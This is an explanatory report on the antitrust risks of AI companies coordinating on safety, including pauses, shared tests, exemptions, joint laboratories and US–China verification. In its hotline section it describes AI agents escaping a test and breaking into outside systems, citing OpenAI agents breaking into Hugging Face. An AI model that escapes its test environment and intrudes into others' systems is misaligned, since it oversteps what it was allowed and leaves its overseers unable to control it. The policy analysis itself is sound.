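Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first show that separate companies agreed on something. The agreement can be unwritten, but a company that independently decides to do what its rivals are doing has not made one.

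Courts usually judge an agreement by one of two tests. They apply the rule of reason in most cases, weighing the agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. They apply the per se rule to agreements that almost always hurt buyers, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and condemn these without hearing any justification.

An ancillary restraint is a restriction that forms part of a larger, legitimate collaboration and is reasonably necessary to make it work. Courts judge it by the rule of reason even if they would condemn the same restriction on its own. Suppose two AI companies test each other's unreleased models and promise not to use what they learn in their own products. The promise restricts both companies, but neither would let the other test its models without it. A promise to delay both models would be harder to defend as ancillary,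 because the companies could run the tests without it.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue. Private plaintiffs who win get three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers pay $240 a year and a slowdown makes a year's subscription worth 5 percent less, their losses are $120 million and the award is $360 million.

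### Four agreements, from least to most risky

| Agreement | Likely test | What could make it illegal |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a vulnerability | Rule of reason, or exempt | The companies also reveal prices or release plans |
| Adopting a common test | Rule of reason | The test shuts out newcomers |
| Delaying releases after a failed test | Uncertain, possibly per se | One company's failure keeps another's product off the market |
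| Capping the pace of development | Probably per se | Rivals limit how fast they improve competing products |

Sharing information about a vulnerability doesn't restrict what any company can sell. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress also exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) sees some merit in the argument that this exemption already covers some AI safety research. Information about a jailbreak that helps hackers fits the exemption fairly well, but a warning that a model can help design a biological virus does not. The antitrust risk grows when companies share unreleased models, because a rival can infer what is coming to market.

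A common test also leaves each company free to decide what to sell, and buyers gain if they can compare the results. The legal danger is that the test could become a barrier to entry, a risk critics already see in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If the Authority's members also agreed not to sell a model that failed, they would be agreeing to delay sales as well as to use a common test.

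The risk of a common delay depends on who makes the promise and to whom. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities should stop work on it and notify its rivals, which would then pause work on similar models until they met certain safety thresholds. Felstead went through the four versions of their scheme:

| How companies come to pause | Antitrust risk |
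|---|---|
| Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which triggers the pauses | Substantial, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| They sign a contract with one another | Considerable, and possibly illegal per se |
| A law requires it | None |

An independent auditor applying fixed criteria helps because it has less room to favour the companies. But one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market, and a court could see the separate contracts as a single arrangement.

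A permanent cap on pace has the weakest defence, because it applies even when no test has found a danger. Companies could argue that judges have little experience of such agreements, which is one reason the Supreme Court has given for not applying the per se rule. They could also point out that some caps would increase today's output. The AI Futures Project's quota, for example, would reserve at least 70 percent of computing power for customers. That reasonably answers a claim that companies are selling less, but customers also pay for the improvements they expect, which the cap would deliberately slow.

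Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a pause needs firm commitments, notice to rivals, verification and consequences for cheating, all of which are also evidence of an agreement among competitors. Courts do not enforce illegal agreements, so if the pact were illegal, the other companies could not sue one that broke its promise. They would have to rely on trust and retaliation alone.

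### Why safety may not be a defence

The most important precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price by requiring clients to choose an engineer before discussing fees. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for buyers, so an industry could not defend restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

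The engineers were describing a race to the bottom, and AI companies that defended a pause in the same way would probably get the same answer from a court. Applying the rule of reason instead of the per se rule might not help them, because the court would then weigh effects on competition, and a reduction in deaths may not count as such an effect.

The decision still lets companies defend an agreement by showing that it makes competition work better. This is a good defence for shared safety tests, because buyers cannot easily see how safe a model is, and publishing the results of a common test would let companies compete on safety as well as price. It is a poor defence for an agreement to pause development, since a pause gives buyers no new information.

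AI companies might also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about limits on televised college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play one another without agreeing on some rules. AI companies might argue that their market also needs common safeguards to survive. But they already sell their models without such an agreement, and the NCAA lost even under the rule of reason.

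Felstead also suggests that judges might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are neither buyers nor sellers. This is the most natural way to distinguish AI from the engineers' case, but a collapsed bridge also kills people who never hired an engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale. In its 1978 decision, the court did not say how large a danger would have to be to justify leniency.

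A company's lawyers may advise against an agreement even if they expect to win in court, because a case could take years and lead to further suits by consumers and states. In the earlier example of a customers' boycott, a company gets 6 if both are careful and 5 if it races alone. If being careful requires an agreement with expected legal costs of more than 1 point, the company again does better by racing.

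### The consumers' lawsuit

The first test of these questions came on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on pacing, when four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country.

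The plaintiffs in the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, allege that the four companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction. They do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says the danger is leaving safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies.

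The complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. As Stan reports, it says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". It relies on this sequence:

| Date | Public statement | How the plaintiffs use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a common slowdown and says some safety talks would need a narrow government waiver | An offer, and a sign that Anthropic knew of the legal risk |
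| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond favourably | Acceptance |
| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law | Intent to go ahead anyway |
| 15 September | OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirms several weeks of talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Proof that the companies were already working together |

An agreement made in public can still be illegal, but it is doubtful that these statements amount to an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint needs facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. None of the executives specified a speed, a date or a penalty in their replies. The talks that Lehane confirmed are better evidence of an agreement, but they were reportedly about safety standards, and SpaceXAI was not among the companies he named.

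The plaintiffs would also have to show that they lost something, which will be hard while there is no public evidence that any of the four companies has slowed overall. Anthropic's later delay might help the plaintiffs a little, but Anthropic presented it as its own decision.

The most worrying part of the complaint is its use of the waiver request as evidence of guilt. Cautious companies may ask for legal clarity even when they believe their plans are lawful. If asking counts against them in court, they have a reason to stop asking, and regulators will learn less about their plans.

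The court does not appear to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026. If it dismisses the case early for lack of an agreement, it will not decide whether companies may lawfully agree on a pause.

### How the government could reduce the risk

The companies could get legal protection in several ways, and the main difference is whether it would stop a private lawsuit like this one.

| Remedy | Who has to act | Effect on private lawsuits | Could it cover a pause? |
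|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Justice Department and FTC | Does not stop them | Yes, but courts need not follow it |
| Business review letter | Justice Department, at a company's request | Does not stop them | Yes, one proposal at a time |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Companies, by notifying both agencies | Rule of reason, and no tripling of damages | No |
| Narrow waiver | Congress | Stops those it covers | Only if Congress says so |
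| Talks convened by government | White House or an agency | Does not stop them by itself | Only with a law behind it |

Guidance would be the quickest option. From 2000 until December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC had guidelines on cooperation between competitors, including "safety zones" for agreements they would presume lawful. One zone covered companies with a combined market share of 20 percent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could compete with it. The leading AI companies would have difficulty qualifying for either, so Felstead wants new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and several respondents asked for protection for AI safety work.

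In a business review letter, the Justice Department responds to a question about one specific plan. It can say that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it declines to say. Felstead thinks the risk that the department will decline may have discouraged AI companies from asking. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intention and does not bind consumers or state attorneys general.

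The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason to companies carrying out a contract for joint research or testing. If they notify the agencies, the act also limits damages to the actual loss, so the $360 million award in the example above would fall to $120 million. Companies that win may be able to recover their legal fees. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, and its guarantee may not cover cooperation without a contract.

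Felstead proposes amending the act to allow pauses in response to specific dangers, such as a newly discovered ability, under a transparent process with a time limit and outside review. Courts would then not condemn such pauses automatically. But they would still apply the engineers' precedent under the rule of reason, so Congress would also need to say that preventing a catastrophe counts as a benefit.

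Felstead also supports a draft by the Law Reform Institute that would copy the cybersecurity exemption. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to prevent or reduce the risks of frontier models, though the Justice Department and the FTC could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft looks well suited to warnings about biological weapons, which the cybersecurity law probably doesn't cover, but it would not clearly protect an agreement to withhold a model.

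Amodei suggested that the government mediate between the companies or "at least enable" their talks. An official who attended could steer the talks away from prices and product plans, but the official's presence would not make them legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it. Likewise, Trump's approval of the White House accord would not protect its signatories if they used their meetings to agree on a release schedule.

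Felstead notes that Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might give such talks more protection. It lets the president consult industry on voluntary agreements for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead leaves open whether it could work for AI safety. Using it would also give the president a lot of influence over which companies take part and on what terms.

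### The argument over an exemption

Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued.

The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion in September, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation would keep newcomers out, while an exemption would let the established companies stop competing with one another. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*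 describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than the narrow waiver for certain safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

Ferguson is right that the combination is dangerous. It is also partly unnecessary, because companies do not have to agree on a limit if a law sets the same one for all of them. An exemption is most useful as a temporary substitute for such a law. But Ferguson's objection does not rule out guidance, and in 2024, before becoming chairman, he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines.

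Hanley and Rao call the request for an exemption a ruse and favour structured safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". There is some evidence for their suspicion, since companies have already exchanged warnings and tested one another's models without an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. But none of this shows that companies could lawfully agree on a pause, and a company could sincerely want an exemption for a pause even if it doesn't need one to share warnings.

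*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, collects antitrust experts' anonymous answers on whether an agreement to slow new capabilities needs special protection. It reports that most opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance, though it does not give the number of experts who replied. One expert wanted "prompt (!)" answers to requests for business review letters, but warned that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

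One expert thought the engineers' case might bar agencies and courts from accepting less competition in exchange for more safety. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law. But if the expert is right about the precedent, guidance cannot remove the legal risk of agreeing to a pause. Even if the agencies promised not to sue, a judge in a private case would still have to follow the Supreme Court.

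The best solution therefore depends on the agreement. Guidance and review letters are probably enough for warnings and common tests, where companies need reassurance more than a change in the law. A limit on pace needs legislation, and it is safer for Congress to set the limit than to let the companies choose their own. Felstead also considers the cleanest answer to be a legal duty to stop at specified danger thresholds, but thinks it the least likely in the near term.

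### The European Union

An American waiver would not protect companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to "limit or control" technical development. An agreement to cap the pace of AI development closely fits that description.

European law has no exact equivalent of the per se rule. Even a serious restriction can in theory qualify for an exemption if it meets four conditions:

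- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- the restriction is indispensable
- it does not eliminate competition

This gives companies a more direct way to argue for a safety pause than American law does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also accept that some benefits to society can count, if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers in the affected market. AI subscribers would share the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe. But the companies would have to prove that the pause was indispensable, which is hard when nobody can measure how much it reduces the risk.

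Joint research is easier to defend because an EU regulation from 2023 automatically exempts many research agreements. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. For competitors, however, the exemption generally applies only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. The largest AI companies might together exceed that share and would then have to justify their agreements case by case. For some safety work, companies need no agreement among themselves, because the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

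The Commission has punished an agreement about technical development. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. As in the American carmakers' case, the companies had agreed to limit a protection rather than a hazard. The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for cleaning-fluid tanks and joint work on dosing software.

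## A joint laboratory and cooperation between countries

The European carmakers could lawfully design a filler neck together because they still competed on the cars themselves. The deepest form of cooperation would replace rival AI projects with a single one, ending the competition between them. OpenAI promised in 2018 to do this in certain circumstances, and researchers have since proposed joint laboratories run by governments. A single project removes the reason to race only among its members, so its value as a safeguard depends heavily on whether other countries would join.

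### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory. The charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements.

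The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows why cooperation could help. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 10, 9.7 and 9.2, everyone knows these figures, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70 percent risk of disaster. If the runner-up drops out, the lead grows to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 percent.

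However, the promise works worst in a close race. If several companies are roughly level, OpenAI can always say it expects to finish first. It also decides alone whether a rival is careful enough and has the right values.

OpenAI has not publicly invoked the promise. The charter is not a contract with rivals, so they could not easily enforce it. Since October 2025 OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests as well as its mission, and shareholders would lose a lot if OpenAI gave up the race to help Anthropic or Google. In September 2026 Altman offered to slow down alongside other laboratories, but that would commit OpenAI to much less than the promise does. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because an agreement with a rival to stop competing could be illegal and regulators could challenge a merger.

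### Why sharing the winnings helps

Take the original two-company payoffs: 6 each if both are careful, 3 each if both race, and 8 for a lone racer against 2 for its careful rival. Suppose each company owns a fraction f of the other's winnings and keeps the rest of its own. If B is careful, A still gets 6 by being careful too, but racing now earns it

8(1 − f) + 2f = 8 − 6f

If B is careful, being careful is better for A once f is above one third. If B races, A gets 2 + 6f by being careful and 3 by racing, so being careful is better once f is above one sixth. Two companies that each held a little over a third of the other would therefore both choose to be careful, without trusting or inspecting each other. In a full merger they would split everything equally, and A would earn only 5 by racing against a careful partner.

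This is a stronger remedy than a promise, but it has limits. The owners still don't count harm to outsiders, so a merged company might move too fast because speed is profitable. A third company that owns no part of the others would also still have a strong incentive to race.

### Two designs for a "CERN for AI"

Twelve European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay according to their national income and share machines that none of them would build alone. Its founding treaty requires it to make its results public and bars it from military work.

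People who want a "CERN for AI" often mean different things. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses a large international safety project that would work beside private companies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else but leave narrower systems alone.

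Neither body exists or has a budget, so some entries in this table are simply the arrangement that fits the design best:

| | Shared safety centre | Single exclusive body |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Willing governments, with companies as partners | Every country able to train frontier models |
| Funding | Government dues and company contributions | Government dues, later perhaps income from its models |
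| Computing | Its own chips, plus access to companies' models | All large-scale frontier training |
| Control of results | Publishes most safety findings | Keeps models secret and shares the benefits among members |
| Companies' own frontier models | Continue | Stop |
| Effect on racing | Small, unless membership carries conditions | Ends the race among members if the ban holds |

AI companies could equip the shared centre with a small share of their computing power. If each of the five developers that Epoch AI tracks gave it 2 percent, the centre would have the equivalent of at least 61,500 H100 chips, about 45 times as many as the five federally funded sites that serve American academics. Researchers could then test safety methods on far larger models than a university can train. But a centre that publishes its findings helps racing companies as much as careful ones. SEMATECH's members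 likewise kept competing in their own laboratories. The centre would do more to discourage racing if only companies that accepted outside testing could use its chips and see its unpublished work.

A frontier AI laboratory costs far more than a physics laboratory. CERN's yearly budget of roughly $1.5 billion would pay for about 11 days of the computing that OpenAI planned to buy in 2026. A single body could take over chips that companies already own, but would have to compensate them.

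Governments have considered an exclusive body before. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. An AI version would face the same dispute, because the leading country would have to give up its lead in return for a promise that inspectors could not yet verify.

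### Objections to a single laboratory

Whoever directed the only frontier laboratory would have enormous power. Sharing control among many governments would reduce the danger of one leader misusing that power, but it would also make the laboratory harder to run. A project belonging to one country would be worse than a joint one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare several possible futures for AI. In one, the American government runs a project that races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They rate the project's risk of misuse as low, because a single project can apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading. But they rate the risks of losing control of AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high.

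Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an internationally coordinated halt, rate such a project as better than today's light regulation only on misuse, and worse on war and authoritarian rule. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning about war is sound. Merging the American companies would end the race between them, but China could see a government-run project as a bid for dominance and start its own project in response.

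A single laboratory could reduce the risk that a leading AI model is stolen. If five companies each have an independent 10 percent chance a year of losing their best model to thieves, the chance that at least one loses it is 41 percent. A joint laboratory would be a more tempting target and would employ people from rival countries, but the overall risk of theft would rise only if it were more than four times as likely to be robbed as each company. A theft from it might do more damage, though, if its models were far more advanced than any company's are now.

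International bodies also decide slowly. CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008. Some delay is welcome if the aim is to slow AI down, but a laboratory whose members can veto one another may take months to switch off a dangerous model.

The loss of varied approaches may be the hardest problem to fix. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, their different methods exposed different weaknesses. A single laboratory could build one mistaken assumption into everything it makes, with no independent group to notice. It could keep two or three separate teams and reward each for finding flaws in the others' work, but they would share management. Customers might also pay more and wait longer for improvements, although private companies could still compete over narrower products.

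The shared centre is the better place to start. It leaves several laboratories in place, and governments can close it if it fails. An exclusive body would protect against racing much better, but only if the ban worked. A government able to verify such a ban could also enforce a limit on pace without taking over the laboratories.

### What one country can gain by slowing down alone

A national laboratory, like a national law, would not bind foreign developers. Suppose that American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and that both advance at the same speed. If the Americans drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, and China draws level after 12 months. The Americans will have made six months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them six extra months for safety work. If they drop to a quarter of full speed, China catches up after eight months,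 and they again gain six. However they spread the slowdown, they can delay by no more than their six-month lead before China catches up.

This is less bleak because China relies on copying, so an American slowdown would slow China too. If Chinese progress falls to three quarters of full speed when the Americans drop to half, China needs 24 months to catch up and the Americans gain 12 months. If China also agreed to half speed, the American lead would never shrink, and the slowdown could continue for as long as both sides wanted.

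The American government can fine American companies, but no authority has similar power over the United States and China, so each country would have to watch the other and be ready to speed up if the other cheated. A country also has more at stake than a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of a race between the two countries, of which only the first is a reason to go faster: a rival might win, the race might lead to war, and humanity might lose control of AI altogether.

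They also argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing. But a government's intentions are hard to see and can change quickly, and an American president is unlikely to trust that China isn't racing without some way to check.

In early 2026, Amodei was much more pessimistic about Chinese cooperation. *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a prediction that if companies in democracies slowed down, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", because nobody could meaningfully enforce an agreement. By September, he was proposing that democratic governments try anyway.

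### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The third step of Amodei's plan is for the United States and other democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. ABC News reports that Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Amodei stresses how hard it would be to verify compliance. The table lists some plausible verification methods.

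| Agreement | How to check it | What a cheater could hide |
|---|---|---|
| No AI for narrow dangerous purposes, such as making biological weapons | Ask the other country's public models for help and see if they refuse | A secret military model |
| Tests before release, possibly through a global standards body | Run the tests jointly and confirm that the released model is the one tested | A model used only internally |
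| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Inspect companies and data centres, and audit how they use their chips | Self-improvement research disguised as other work |

A ban on helping people make biological weapons is the easiest to agree on because neither government gains much by breaking it. A model that helps terrorists make a virus also threatens the country that built it. But the ban would be hard to verify inside a military laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

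When inspectors test a model before release, they could compute a digital fingerprint, a short code derived from the model's weights, and later compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. Any change to the weights would change the fingerprint, so the company would have to report updates. The comparison would be easy for the many Chinese models that anyone can download. But joint tests for hacking would show each country what the other's best model can do, and neither would want to hand over an unreleased model that could be used as a cyberweapon.

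The speed limit matters most for racing and is the hardest to verify. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent, and argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. But satellites could count missile silos, whereas AI, as Rendall and colleagues point out, "escapes easy counting". Even METR, with access inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate the company's pace.

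Chips are easier to find than research. Barnett and Scher think that, because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, rivals can probably see a good deal of each other's projects today, though this could change. Inspectors who find a data centre still have to learn what it is running. They might start by checking that large clusters are serving customers, as the AI Futures Project proposes for American companies.

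Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries have agreed to run at half speed, and one secretly returns to full speed. If the other notices after three months, the cheater has gained a lead of only

(1 − 0.5) × 3 = 1.5 months

A country that starts six months ahead can tolerate that, but one that starts level might not, especially if AI does most of the research and a small lead grows quickly.

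Verification methods will take time to develop, so governments would need to start before they agree on any limit. The Washington think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that a president will have to decide in an emergency, without first having years to set up an expert bureaucracy. If so, negotiators will have only the tools that already exist.

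### The US–China hotline

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks. Less than a week later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

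Bessent said in November that the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before release and keep people in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi had stated more narrowly that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

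A hotline between governments could prevent a war that nobody wants. If American AI agents escaped a test and broke into Chinese power companies, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help both sides stop the agents. China would have to believe them, though, and a government could also blame a runaway model for an attack it had ordered.

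According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements as of mid-November did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government may also hesitate to report an incident that reveals how capable its models are, just as companies do. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue involves no commitment to slow development. The two countries have started on the easier parts of Amodei's ladder by agreeing to discuss testing, but they have not agreed to carry out any tests.

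### National institutes and the United Nations

Ten governments, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, launched a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. In one exercise, its members tested the same models in ten languages, which can show whether safeguards that work in English fail in other languages. In late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members can agree on methods, but the network cannot make a company submit a model, and China does not belong to it.

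China is also promoting its own system of cooperation. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that a Chinese state institute launched an initiative in July to pool tests and evaluation resources, and that 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. Pax Silica, an American initiative on chip and AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. If the two groups develop separate tests, a common standard will be harder to reach.

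The United Nations brings both sides together. On 6 and 7 July 2026 it held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. Organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many countries are more worried about missing out on AI than about racing too fast, so a joint laboratory would have to share its benefits as well as its warnings to win their support.

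The UN's new 40-member scientific panel presented its first report at the meeting. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, but its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its work. A body that both the United States and China regard as neutral could be valuable if they ever need someone to judge a disputed test. But the United States sent only a working-level delegation to Geneva, and the dialogue has a mandate for just one more session, in New York in May 2027.

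An agreement on pace wouldn't need all 193 UN member states to sign at first. According to the panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A limit on both countries would cover about 90 percent of that power, though other countries would have to join before companies moved their data centres there to avoid the limit.

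### Chips, copying and trust

A new American rule on chips took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes big disagreements over AI chips and export controls that the summit left unresolved. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new curbs among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

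The governments are also arguing about distillation, which American companies already work together to detect. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters. The accusation makes technical cooperation harder, because access that helps an inspector understand a model can also help a rival copy it.

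Amodei wants both to coordinate with China on safety and to keep the export controls. The two aims can support each other, because controls that protect the American lead give American companies more room to slow down. But China has little reason to help preserve a lead it is trying to close.

Keeping chips out of the talks made it easier to agree on a hotline. To agree on a speed limit, the two governments would probably have to discuss chips, because China most wants computing power from the United States, which would most need inspections in return. Selling chips in exchange for inspections would be risky, because China could keep the chips and expel the inspectors. Renting out computing power in monitored data centres outside China would be safer, because the United States could cut off access if China broke the agreement. The November rule restricts such access, although its licences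 could become part of a bargain.
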